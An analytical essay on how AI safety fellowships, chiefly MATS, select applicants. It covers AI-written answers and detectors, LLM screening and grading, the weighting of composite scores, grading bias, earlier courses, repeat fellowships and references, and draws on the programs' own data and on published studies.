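Mentors form their first impression of an applicant largely from written answers, and language models now write many of those answers. Some programs also use models to grade the answers. In summer 2026, MATS had models score applications before any mentor read them. MATS also checked the answers with Pangram, a commercial tool that estimates whether AI wrote a text.

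### How much applicants use AI

Pangram scores each answer from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* counts an answer as flagged if it scores 0.9 or more. Of the 2,104 applicants with enough text to analyze, 772 (37%) had at least one flagged answer. Borderline scores were rare. Only one of the 1,977 answers to the most common question scored between the extremes.

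| Answer | Answers checked | Flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the applicant's top three AI risks | 1,977 | 22% |
| Writing samples | 685 | 9% |
| Empirical track questions | 1,588 | 35% |
| Policy & Strategy questions | 407 | 43% |
| Technical Governance questions | 347 | 51% |

The two governance tracks had the highest rates, although MATS looks for strong writers in policy. Writing samples had the lowest rate, perhaps because some applicants sent older work.

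These rates are not unusual. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. In the 2025 round, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that AI had probably mostly written, although the program made everyone sign a statement that they had not done this. The share was 69% among international applicants and 39% among domestic ones. MATS's lower figure could mean that its applicants used AI less, or that people who work with language models are better at disguising it.

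### What a detector can get wrong

AI-text detectors can flag people who wrote every word themselves, and the risk varies greatly between detectors. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022. One detector flagged almost none of the manuscripts and another flagged all of them. Professional editing of the English didn't reliably reduce false positives. After editing, one detector's false positive rate fell from 17% to 8%, while another's rose from 25% to 32%.

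Park and colleagues didn't test Pangram, which has done much better in other tests. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) tested an early version of Pangram on essays that applicants to a teaching fellowship in Ghana wrote before ChatGPT existed. No essay scored above 0.44, so MATS's threshold would have flagged none of them.

Later versions of Pangram also look accurate. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period when there should have been almost no AI text. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (2026), by Pangram developers Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, reports a false-positive rate of 0.0041%. But that report came out in July 2026, after MATS had chosen its summer cohort, so MATS was presumably using an older and somewhat weaker version.

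Checking more answers per applicant makes a detector more likely to flag someone wrongly. If it wrongly flags a share f of human answers, and its errors are independent, the chance that an honest applicant with n answers gets at least one flag is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. MATS checked about 2.4 answers per applicant. Even if f were 1%, far above Pangram's rates, about 2.4% of honest applicants would be flagged. That is about 50 people if all 2,104 applicants wrote their own answers, so false positives can't account for most of the 772 flagged applicants.

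Detectors are riskier to use on short answers. Turnitin, another detection company, reported that its tool was biased against non-native writers only on texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). MATS's current questions ask for roughly 200 to 600 words, so some answers would fall below that limit. The same paper mentions anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI-generated text.

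It is also unclear what should count as an error, because a flag is good evidence about who wrote the sentences, while a mentor mostly wants to know who did the thinking. An applicant may work out an argument alone, then have a model put it into fluent English. MATS acknowledges that Pangram may flag non-native speakers who used ChatGPT or Grammarly only for editing. Another applicant may take every idea from a model and rewrite it in their own words, which a detector will probably miss. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) treats the source of the ideas and the source of the prose as separate questions, and doesn't score Pangram on human ideas in AI prose.

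### Why flagged applicants did worse

Pangram flagged 430 applicants' answers about AI risks as AI-written and judged 1,546 to be human. Streams ranked 5.1% of the applicants in the first group and 9.7% in the second. Allowing for sampling error, the gap is about 2 to 7 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. MATS's commentary refers to an "implicit penalty" for AI writing that "seems to work".

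The data don't show that applicants did worse because they used a model to write their answers, since the two groups contain different people. Applicants who use a model this way may be less experienced, less interested in the program or in a hurry. The flagged group also had lower composite scores on average (1.47, compared with 1.69 for the other group). It is also not known whether mentors saw Pangram's results or noticed the AI prose themselves.

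Isley and colleagues could separate these explanations, at least roughly. In their 2023 and 2024 data, each AI-written essay was associated with a 7.7-percentage-point lower chance of admission. After they adjusted for about 400 other facts about the applicants, including grades, test scores and recommendation letters, the difference was 1.5 points. About four fifths of the raw gap therefore reflected other differences between applicants who used AI and those who didn't. If MATS's gap shrank in the same proportion, less than one point would remain, though MATS's applicants may differ too much from those in the study for the comparison to hold.

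The remaining 1.5 points may be a real penalty. The school ran no detector, so any penalty had to come from its readers. In a separate exercise, Isley and colleagues asked admissions staff to guess which essays AI had written. The staff's guesses had an AUC of 0.70, well above chance but far from reliable. They also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even after the study adjusted for essay quality and actual AI authorship. An applicant who wrote their own essay can therefore get a lower rating because their style resembles a model's, even if the school uses no detector.

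### When good prose becomes cheap

Written answers are useful for selection only if suitable applicants write better ones than unsuitable applicants. Suppose half of a mentor's applicants are suitable for the project, and 80% of them but only 20% of the rest write an answer that engages closely with the mentor's research. A mentor who reads such an answer can be 80% confident that the applicant is suitable. If language models enable every applicant to submit such an answer, the mentor can be only 50% confident, because half of all applicants are suitable.

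Two studies of Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs, have measured a loss of this kind. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored used to improve a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids of $30 to $250. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

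Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals carried no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, and part of the effect comes from workers competing harder on price, which fellowship applicants don't do.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same website before and after April 2023, when it gave some workers a tool that wrote cover letters in one click. The correlation between how well a letter was tailored and the worker's chance of a reply fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which letters the tool had written. The correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%, so employers seem to have turned to track records instead.

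If mentors react the same way, they will rely more on publications, past employers and references. That would hurt people like the autumn 2026 applicant described earlier, who had no machine learning on their résumé and credited a written answer with getting them an interview.

*Labor market signals* (2026) reports field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't get applicants more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standardized passages that recruiters gave little weight. This suggests asking applicants for a specific research plan and dropping general questions about motivation. But research plans may become less useful for selection, because models are getting better at writing them too.

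### Rules on AI use

For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS forbids applicants from using language models for any part of the application unless a form or test explicitly permits it. It monitors for AI use and may disqualify people who break the rule. MATS stated the same rule for winter 2026. It is less clear what applicants for summer 2026 were told, since the analysis of that round recommended making the policy more explicit. Neel Nanda's stream encourages applicants to use models on its research task.

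Organizations outside AI safety set different limits on the use of AI in applications. Knight-Hennessy Scholars' *Policy on AI Use* covers a graduate scholarship at Stanford, and UCAR's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Tools in Application Materials* covers programs at an American atmospheric research organization. The Goldwater Scholarship Foundation's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* covers a scholarship for American science students.

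| Organization | What applicants may do | Disclosure or enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | Nothing, unless a form or test permits it | Monitors; may disqualify |
| Knight-Hennessy Scholars | Brainstorm, organize early ideas, fix spelling and grammar | Application must be the applicant's own work |
| UCAR | Use AI like a colleague or proofreader | Some programs require disclosure; detectors may trigger extra review |
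| Goldwater Scholarship Foundation | Use AI, within set rules | Applicants say whether they used it; reviewers see the answer but don't score it |

Most applicants in the public policy study broke a ban they had signed. Strict enforcement can also exclude people a program might accept. If MATS had disqualified everyone with a flagged answer about AI risks in summer 2026, it would have lost about 22 people whom streams later ranked. Extra review, as at UCAR, gives honest applicants a chance to explain themselves.

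Asking applicants to disclose their use of language models avoids the need for a detector, but it works only if they believe that reviewers will ignore what they declare. Applicants have reason to doubt this, because in *Labor market signals*, recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on good letters written by people.

### How MATS turns an application into a number

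For the summer 2026 cohort, a model first rejected applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Models then graded the others against written rubrics. For the empirical track, MATS combined the grades into the composite score, which runs from 0 to 4:

Composite = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution combines machine-learning engineering, software engineering and mathematics. Relevance is 1.0 for direct research experience, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience.

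Robin, a hypothetical applicant, has grades of 3 for research skills, 2 for machine-learning engineering, 4 for software engineering, 1 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills.

1. Technical execution is 0.50 × 2 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 1 = 2.4.
2. If Robin's research is directly relevant, the composite is 0.50 × 3 + 0.35 × 2.4 + 0.15 × 3 = 2.79.
3. If the research is in an adjacent field, the composite is 2.57. If it is in a distant one, the composite is 2.19.

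Changing the relevance label on Robin's field from direct to distant lowers Robin's score by 0.60 points. Raising the mathematics grade from 1 to the maximum of 4 would add only 0.21. Empirical applicants who reached the mentors averaged 2.46, so the relevance label alone can move Robin from above that average to below it.

MATS chose its composite weights by judgment. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* tests them against equal weights and against weights fitted to the streams' choices, using 480 applicants who reached the mentors and had complete grades. Streams ranked 65 of these applicants.

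| Attribute | MATS's weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research skills, adjusted for relevance | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 0.175 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Software engineering | 0.105 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Soft skills | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| AUC for being ranked | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.710 |

MATS's weights did no better than equal weights for all five attributes. The fitted weights did slightly better, but they had the advantage of being tested on the same people used to fit them, and the margins of error overlap widely. I wouldn't conclude from 65 ranked people that machine-learning engineering deserves no weight.

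The choice of weights can still matter a lot to an individual. If Robin's grades for software engineering and mathematics were swapped, the directly relevant score would fall from 2.79 to 2.69 under MATS's formula but rise from 2.68 to 2.94 under the fitted weights.

The formula for policy applicants replaces technical execution with analytical communication. MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* reports that the resulting scores had an AUC of 0.71 for Policy & Strategy and 0.75 for Technical Governance. The research-skills grade alone had an AUC of 0.79 among the 423 applicants with policy grades. That sample is slightly different, but the result gives little reason to think the other grades add much.

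### Why the AUC falls from 0.82 to 0.68

MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 for all 1,683 empirical applicants. This figure is partly circular because streams could rank only the 791 who reached them.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose MATS had let through the 791 applicants whose surnames came first in the alphabet, and mentors had then ranked 147 of them without regard to their names. Of the 1,536 unranked applicants, 892 would come later in the alphabet than every ranked applicant. The other 644 would come later than a given ranked applicant about half the time. Alphabetical order would therefore predict who was ranked with an AUC of (892 + 322)/1,536, or 0.79. MATS's actual cut was less strict, because some low scorers got through by other routes, but an AUC of 0.82 for the real score is still weak evidence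 that it works.

By contrast, range restriction lowers the AUC of 0.68 among applicants who reached the mentors. The AUC would probably have been higher if mentors had read every application. The table divides the empirical applicants into fifths by composite score, and its last column covers only people whom mentors could have chosen.

| Fifth by composite score | Reached the mentors | Ranked, of all applicants | Ranked, of those who reached the mentors |
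|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 16% | 0.9% | 5% |
| Second | 30% | 2.7% | 9% |
| Middle | 31% | 3.0% | 10% |
| Fourth | 58% | 8.4% | 14% |
| Highest | 99.7% | 28.7% | 29% |

Mentors ranked high scorers about five times as often as low scorers, so the score does carry information about what they want. Still, they passed over most people even in the top fifth. (MATS's commentary says they ranked 60–70% of the top tenth. That is impossible, because the top fifth contained only 97 ranked people, who would make up 57% of the top tenth if all of them were in it.)

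### Did the model's advice help mentors?

The model used for the first screening also generated advice on how well each applicant fitted particular streams, and mentors saw this advice. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* compares that advice with the mentors' decisions for 9,143 pairs of an applicant and a stream they applied to.

| Model's advice | Pairs | Ranked by the stream | Share ranked |
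|---|---|---|---|
| Strong advance | 2,058 | 122 | 5.9% |
| Lean advance | 6,282 | 129 | 2.1% |
| Lean reject | 801 | 6 | 0.7% |
| Strong reject | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| All pairs | 9,143 | 257 | 2.8% |

MATS emphasizes recall, the share of ranked pairs that the model had recommended advancing. Recall was 97.7%, but the model recommended advancing 8,340 of the 9,143 pairs, and picking that many at random would give a recall of about 91%. Streams ranked 3.0% of the pairs the model recommended, barely more than the 2.8% they ranked overall. It would be unfair to fault the model's judgment for that small difference, because streams ranked only 257 pairs, which is 3.1% of 8,340, so the share could not have been higher than that.

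The finer categories were more useful. Streams ranked "strong advance" pairs nearly three times as often as "lean advance" ones. The rejections were also somewhat informative. Streams ranked 6 of the 803 rejected pairs, compared with the roughly 23 they would have ranked at the average rate. But the advice did little to shorten the list for most mentors, since four of the 46 streams account for more than half of the rejections and seven streams had none. In one stream, the mentors ranked 3 of the 11 applicants the model had advised against.

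Even these modest signs of accuracy may be inflated, because the advice can influence mentors' decisions. A busy mentor who sees "strong advance" may read that application more carefully, and one who sees "lean reject" may skip it. MATS could test the advice by hiding it from a random half of the mentors and comparing how often each half's decisions match it.

### Do models choose better than staff?

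The strongest evidence on automated screening comes from the teaching fellowship in Ghana. Awuah and colleagues randomly assigned 697 applications to staff, to staff who could see grades from GPT-4, or to GPT-4 alone. Applicants who passed then attended a day of interviews and exercises, where different assessors evaluated them without knowing how they had been chosen. When GPT-4 screened alone, the share of applicants whom the fellowship eventually hired rose by 11 percentage points, or 73%. Showing staff GPT-4's grades brought no clear improvement. When staff disagreed with GPT-4, they overrode it more than 80% of the time.

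The result may not apply to a program with a fixed number of places. Everyone above a set score got an interview, and GPT-4 graded more generously than staff, so part of its advantage may have come from sending more people to interview. MATS can't do that because its mentors have limited time.

Other organizations keep a person in charge of the decision, but the more time they save, the less that person can check. *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes a summer research program at Purdue University where GPT-5.2 graded about 1,200 statements for $25. A coordinator then reviewed the results in about four hours, an average of 12 seconds per applicant. The model had to support each grade with a quote from the statement so that the coordinator could check it quickly.

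Purdue also found that the model graded better when the rubric described observable behavior, such as applying for competitive opportunities, than when it listed "contagious enthusiasm". Three models gave strong statements similar totals, but their totals for weak statements typically differed by four or more points out of 18. A program that rejects its lowest-scoring applicants therefore relies on the least consistent grades. Aggarwal and colleagues did not formally compare the grades with those of human reviewers.

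MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* found that human reviewers' scores were more closely associated with later mentor evaluations than a model's simple sorting of résumés was. The comparison covered only 86 fellows from one cohort and 59 from another, and it didn't test the full composite score.

### Bias in automated grading

A model can apply the same rubric to everyone and still favor some applicants for irrelevant reasons. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan tested 14 models on matched résumés whose names suggested different races or genders. The bias reversed direction between generations of models, and only one model favored names associated with White applicants. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes several earlier studies in which models favored women and one that found the opposite. It suggests that the wording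 of the task and the job description may matter. A program therefore can't rely on an old audit after it changes its model or prompt.

Human review can reduce bias, but it needs time. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya, 2026) found that recruiters on a real recruitment platform produced candidate lists that were fairer by gender than those from automated matching alone, and that more deliberation made the lists fairer still. A 12-second check probably wouldn't have the same effect.

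Models may also prefer their own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested this with 2,245 résumés written before generative AI became common. Several models produced their own versions of the résumés and were then asked to choose between versions. Most of the models preferred their own version to the human one, even after adjustment for quality. In simulated hiring, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the text, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the preference by 17–63%. The study used models from the GPT-4o generation, so the size of the effect may differ today.

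In MATS's data, applicants with flagged answers had slightly lower composite scores. Self-preference could still have raised their scores, because the same people might have scored even lower with answers in their own words. MATS could test this by having a model reword a few hundred old applications without changing the facts, then grading both versions. At Purdue's prices, that would cost less than $50. No AI safety program appears to have published such a test, or an audit of its automated grades by race, gender or nationality.

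### Does the law apply?

In June 2026, as Gao and colleagues note, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling doesn't establish that any discrimination took place.

The case also concerns employment, and a fellowship may not count as a job. MATS describes its stipends as private grants for independent research and participation in an educational seminar. A company fellowship that also serves as early hiring looks more like recruitment.

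In the European Union, the AI Act treats both recruitment and admission to education or vocational training as high-risk uses of AI, so the distinction may matter less there. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It is uncertain how far either law applies to a fellowship in Berkeley or London that accepts applicants from Europe. Under the GDPR, much would depend on whether a person meaningfully reviewed each rejection. MATS's outline of its summer 2026 process describes screening and grading by models before the mentor stage, but doesn't mention staff reviewing individual rejections.

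## Do earlier courses and fellowships help?

An applicant who expects a weak grade can first take a course or do a smaller project, and several programs advertise themselves as such preparation. BlueDot promises participants in its *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* that their write-up will become a public signal of their skills, and SPAR makes a similar claim about the work its mentors and participants produce. But few programs require such preparation, and there is little evidence that it improves an applicant's chances.

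### The usual sequence

The usual route runs from an introductory course to a skills course, then a part-time mentored project and finally a full-time fellowship. BlueDot's *AGI Strategy* is a starting point for newcomers and people who want an overview before specializing. They can then take BlueDot's technical course, followed by the Project Sprint, in which participants spend 25 hours on a project such as extending a paper or improving research code. ARENA teaches machine-learning engineering, and SPAR offers supervised research to participants, including people with no research experience. The technical course, the sprint, ARENA and one SPAR project together take roughly 280 to 515 hours, assuming 40-hour weeks at ARENA.

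Most fellowships don't require applicants to have completed earlier courses or fellowships. LASR Labs has taken people with doctorates in chemistry or physics who had never worked directly on AI safety research. The Center on Long-Term Risk is more demanding. It primarily wants people with research experience for the empirical stream of its 2026 summer fellowship, and it counts work done at earlier fellowships such as MATS.

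| Program | Step | Earlier experience |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, *AGI Strategy* | Introductory course | None needed |
| BlueDot, Project Sprint | Short project | Prefers graduates of its technical course; accepts equivalent knowledge |
| ARENA | Skills course | Wants programming skill and engagement with AI safety |
| SPAR | Part-time mentored project | No research experience required; some projects need specific skills |
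| LASR Labs | Full-time fellowship | No specific experience required |
| MATS | Full-time fellowship | No AI safety experience required |
| Anthropic | Full-time fellowship | No papers or machine-learning experience required |
| CLR, empirical stream | Full-time fellowship | Prefers research experience, including earlier fellowships |

Later steps are not always harder to enter. ARENA describes itself as "not a true entry-level" program, while SPAR, which usually comes later in the sequence, is open to undergraduates with no research experience. People also take the steps out of order. Three of ARENA's participants in January 2026 were already AI safety researchers. SPAR accepts a past fellowship at MATS, Astra or GovAI as a qualification for mentoring, so some people may return to this part-time step as mentors.

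MATS used to be stricter about the first step. By the winter 2024–25 cohort, it already had a rule that admitted fellows who hadn't taken a safety course should complete one before training. In summer 2023, MATS ran a safety course for its fellows, but about a quarter of them attended none of the discussion groups. Some mentors had told fellows to put other reading first.

An earlier course or fellowship can still help applicants after a program stops requiring it. MATS made offers to only 5.7% of its applicants in summer 2026, so an optional qualification could decide many cases. Applicants also got a higher composite score if their research experience matched their chosen streams, so a SPAR project on a related subject could help even though MATS didn't require one.

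### How many fellows come from other programs?

The best public figures come from *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, in which Clay examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships. Only 12.4% had done another fellowship beforehand, and 11.1% did one afterward. The table shows the five fellowships with the most profiles. Talos Network, the least familiar of them, focuses on placing people in jobs.

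| Fellowship | Profiles | Did a fellowship before | Did a fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

MATS seems to come late in people's progress through the field. Excluding three people who did other fellowships both before and after MATS, 30 did one before and 12 did one after. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Clay describes ERA as a feeder for other fellowships, but the evidence is that 17 people did another fellowship after ERA and 8 did one before, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

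Clay also counted direct moves between particular programs: 13 between MATS and SPAR, 9 between MATS and AI Safety Camp, 7 between MATS and ARENA, and, in governance, 13 between GovAI and ERA. These counts combine both directions, so at most 6% of the MATS profiles show someone arriving straight from SPAR. On these figures, a small minority of fellows followed the full sequence of programs.

The true shares are probably higher. Clay estimates that the profiles cover between a third and a half of all alumni, and thinks people often leave less competitive programs off LinkedIn. Somebody who went on to MATS has little reason to list a part-time project there. The profiles also include current participants, who haven't had time to do anything afterward.

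None of this shows whether SPAR or ARENA improves an applicant's chances at MATS. That would require knowing how many SPAR and ARENA alumni applied and were rejected, and no program seems to publish that number.

### Three reasons alumni might do better

If graduates of a skills course won fellowships more often than other applicants, the course might have taught them something useful, reviewers might trust the course's name, or the course might have picked people who would have succeeded without it.

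There is some evidence that participants learn from these programs. ARENA's January 2026 participants rated their ability in interpretability at 3.7 out of 10 before the program and 7.0 after it. Their ratings rose from 4.0 to 7.0 in reinforcement learning and from 4.5 to 7.9 in evaluating language models. They also estimated that learning the material alone would have taken about nine weeks, compared with four in the program. Self-ratings are a weak measure of skill, and ARENA had no comparison group, but a month of full-time practice very likely taught them something.

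Participants say they gain connections, confidence and a stronger résumé as well as skills. ARENA asked its previous cohort about their most valuable gains. Of the 46 benefits it counted in their answers, 14 were personal connections, 13 were confidence and 11 were machine-learning skills. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 people credited the program with improving their research or technical skill, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. MATS wrote in its commentary that alumni named skill less often than connections and résumés, but skill was the most common single answer. The survey was optional, and alumni who felt they had benefited were probably more likely to respond.

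A reviewer can reasonably count a course in an applicant's favor even if the course taught nothing. ARENA tests applicants' coding and interviews them before admitting them, so a mentor who sees ARENA on a résumé knows that someone has already checked the applicant's programming. But an applicant deciding whether to spend five weeks in London needs to know whether attending would change anything. A funder has even more reason to care, because a course that only helps its graduates win places over equally able people adds nothing to the field.

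A lottery and some blind reviewing could separate the three explanations. Imagine that 20% of a course's graduates win a fellowship, compared with 6% of other applicants:

1. The course identifies twice as many suitable people as it has places for, and draws names at random. If 12% of those who lose the draw win a fellowship anyway, then 6 of the 14 percentage points come from whom the course attracts and accepts.
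2. The other 8 points come from attending. To divide them, the fellowship hides the name of the course from a random half of its reviewers. If graduates succeed 15% of the time with those reviewers, the name is worth 5 points.
3. The last 3 points are what people gained apart from the name. That includes skill, but also confidence and contacts.

The lottery would be difficult to run because it would need about 325 people on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 20% and 12%. ARENA would need about eleven rounds to admit 325 people. BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, so it could run such a trial much sooner, but its shorter course probably has a smaller effect, which would take more people to detect.

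ARENA's records already allow a rougher comparison. Four of the people ARENA selected for its sixth round and nine of those it selected for its seventh didn't attend. These 13 people passed the same selection as the participants but didn't take the course in the round they were selected for. They are too few to support firm conclusions, and their reasons for not attending could affect the comparison. Of the 31 people selected for the sixth round, three deferred to the next one and one took a job instead. Still, following up with such people would take almost no effort.

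No AI safety program appears to have published any of these comparisons.

### Previous engagement in the MATS data

Among MATS's summer 2026 applicants, how many kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had done barely predicted whether the streams ranked them, and how long they had been involved was a slightly better predictor. The table gives the AUC for each measure from MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, with its 95% interval and the number of people.

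| Measure | All applicants | Empirical applicants who reached the mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds of engagement | 0.525 (0.501–0.547; 2,203 people) | 0.518 (0.494–0.542; 791 people) |
| Years of engagement | 0.597 (0.549–0.646; 1,235 people) | 0.573 (0.510–0.632; 470 people) |

An AUC of 0.525 is close to chance, but the measure is too crude to show that courses are useless. It counts categories of activity, so someone who has taken three courses scores the same as someone who has taken one. Someone who spent a weekend on each of two kinds of activity scores higher than someone who spent two years on a single research program.

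Ties also pull the figure toward 0.5, because a tied pair of applicants counts as half a success. If 60% of pairs were tied, an AUC of 0.525 would mean that the ranked applicant had the higher count in 56% of the remaining pairs, which would still be a weak result. MATS hasn't published the number of ties.

MATS had usable figures on years of engagement for only 56% of applicants. Applicants described the length of their engagement in their own words, and MATS extracted a number automatically, discarding answers of more than 80 characters. People with long or complicated histories may have written the longest answers, so the missing group could include some of the most experienced applicants. Years of engagement also tend to increase with age and research experience, and mentors may have been responding to those.

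An error in the application form prevents any general comparison between courses. Applicants who said they had taken a course saw the follow-up questions about research programs, and those who said they had taken part in a research program saw the questions about courses. Their answers about which one they attended are unreliable unless they selected both options. MATS could compare courses among applicants who selected both, but those applicants aren't typical. So the data can't show whether ARENA graduates did better than BlueDot graduates, or whether either group did better than people who had taken no course.

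The data also don't show whether earlier training makes people better fellows. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares mentor evaluations with coding scores, education and reviewers' grades, but not with earlier courses or fellowships.

Two applicants' accounts suggest that completed research counts for more than attending a course. The applicant who received five offers from MATS in 2024 had failed in earlier rounds and came to think the main obstacle had been a lack of exciting AI safety research to show, more than the number of mentors approached. The autumn 2026 applicant described earlier got a place with no machine learning on their résumé, but already had a first-author paper on automated planning and two papers in mathematics.

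### Repeated fellowships

If a fellowship is meant to lead to a job, finishing one and starting another looks wasteful. Clay was surprised that more than a tenth of fellows did this, and said it "doesn't feel enormously efficient". A commenter on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* argued that people who just start on work they think needs doing accomplish more than people who think in terms of applications and open positions. Another said that most people can find four to eight hours a week for such work alongside a job. Over six months, that is 100 to 200 hours, far more than the Project Sprint asks for.

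Others see nothing wrong with a second fellowship. A commenter on Clay's post described fellowships as funding and mentorship for a career change, which might take one person three months and another six. A second commenter had found that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, and compared these repeat participants to undergraduates who do several internships.

Employers give this reply some support. In MATS's late-2025 interviews, organizations said they were short of senior people to supervise juniors, so they hired mainly people who needed little supervision. They also thought three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close guidance. A capable person can therefore finish one fellowship without having shown that they can work independently. A second fellowship helps most if it gives them more independence than the first,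 because repeating closely guided work would not show this either.

More experience doesn't create more jobs, however. A commenter on tilmanr's post argued that paid positions are scarce because the field is short of funding. If so, some repeat fellows are taking up mentors' time while they wait for a job to open. If 10% of a 120-person cohort are returning fellows, they fill 12 places that newcomers could have had. Returning fellows are a safer choice because the program has already seen them work. Newcomers may gain more from a place, but nobody has measured the difference.

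Some of the organizations MATS interviewed suggested four-week work trials as a cheaper way to identify good candidates. They expected to assess four to five times as many people this way, but with less research output. For someone who already has the skills and only needs to prove them, a trial would be a better use of time than another 12-week fellowship.

Long chains of fellowships seem to be rare. Clay's per-program figures imply that only about 2% of fellows had done another fellowship both before and after the program in question. Clay also estimated that 80% of alumni now work in AI safety, but this was a quick judgment without a formal definition, and several readers were surprised that it was so high. It is less clear why some people return for another fellowship. One commenter wondered how many do it mainly for the stipend. A research grant would serve those people equally well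 and let the mentor take someone else.

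## How much do references and personal ties matter?

Courses and fellowships give people contacts as well as skills, and contacts can help with the next application. One participant in the 2024 round of ARENA said they had been "totally lacking" connections as an outsider. In 2026, speakers from MATS and Apollo Research, a safety organization, gave careers talks and answered questions at ARENA. At the end of that course, six participants were being considered for AI safety jobs. Two of those openings came directly from working at ARENA and its shared office.

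Personal ties can matter at different stages. Shared communities, such as university groups and online forums, matter first, because they affect who hears of a program and who can get advice on applying. Referrals, in which an alumnus, staff member or friend recommends someone, usually also come before the application. In 2023, MATS (then called SERI MATS) let anyone recommend a person and then sent that person the application. Pivotal pays for successful recommendations, and the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours has restarted its headhunting program.

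In summer 2026, MATS didn't collect formal references until the second stage, when mentors could read them while choosing among the remaining applicants. Anthropic, OpenAI and Astra also ask for references. Knowing a mentor can matter at any point, since a mentor may encourage someone to apply, recognize their name on the form and already know how they work.

Doctors also distinguish personal knowledge of an applicant from formal letters. The American Medical Association's *Top 5 factors fellowship program directors look for in applicants* describes a survey of 32 applicants to fellowships in children's ear, nose and throat surgery. They thought interviews should count most, followed by personal knowledge of the applicant or a colleague's recommendation, and they ranked letters lower.

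### References in the MATS data

MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* sorts summer 2026 applicants' referees by the referees' workplaces. Each applicant could name two referees. No other program seems to have published results by type of referee.

| Referee's workplace | Applicants | Ranked | Ranked, all other applicants | Ranked, others who named a referee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
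| AI safety organization | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| Academia, AI | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% | 9.7% |
| Government or policy organization | 147 | 12.2% | 8.3% | 10.2% |
| Unclassified | 76 | 11.8% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Academia, social science, humanities or policy | 223 | 10.3% | 8.4% | 10.4% |
| AI industry | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| Academia, other sciences | 444 | 9.7% | 8.3% | 10.6% |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% | 11.6% |

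The fourth column includes 412 people with no referee on record, of whom streams ranked only three. Most of them had probably left the process before they needed to name anyone, so including them makes every kind of referee look useful. The last column, calculated from the same counts, leaves them out. Without them, the advantage of a safety-organization referee falls only from 12.4 percentage points to 10.7, and is still too large to put down to chance. The advantage of a referee in academic AI falls from 4.1 points to 1.6, and could easily be due to chance.

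In the table, applicants with government or policy referees had a higher success rate, 12.2% against 8.3%. MATS's commentary nevertheless says that these referees count against applicants, and attributes this to the lower success rates of the policy tracks. With only 147 such applicants, the gap is small enough to be chance, so there is no good evidence that government referees help or hurt. Only referees from other industries were associated with a clearly lower success rate.

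Among the 791 empirical applicants who reached the mentors, the share with a referee from a safety organization was about 14 percentage points higher for those who were ranked than for those who weren't. Having such a referee predicted who would be ranked with an AUC of 0.568 (95% interval 0.533 to 0.607), since the AUC for a yes-or-no signal is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two shares.

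In the whole pool, 26% of ranked applicants and 10% of the rest had a safety-organization referee, which gives an AUC of 0.58, so the association was about as strong at the mentor stage as overall. Having such a referee is a fairly good sign. The AUC is still low because about three quarters of the ranked applicants didn't have one, so we can infer little from not having one.
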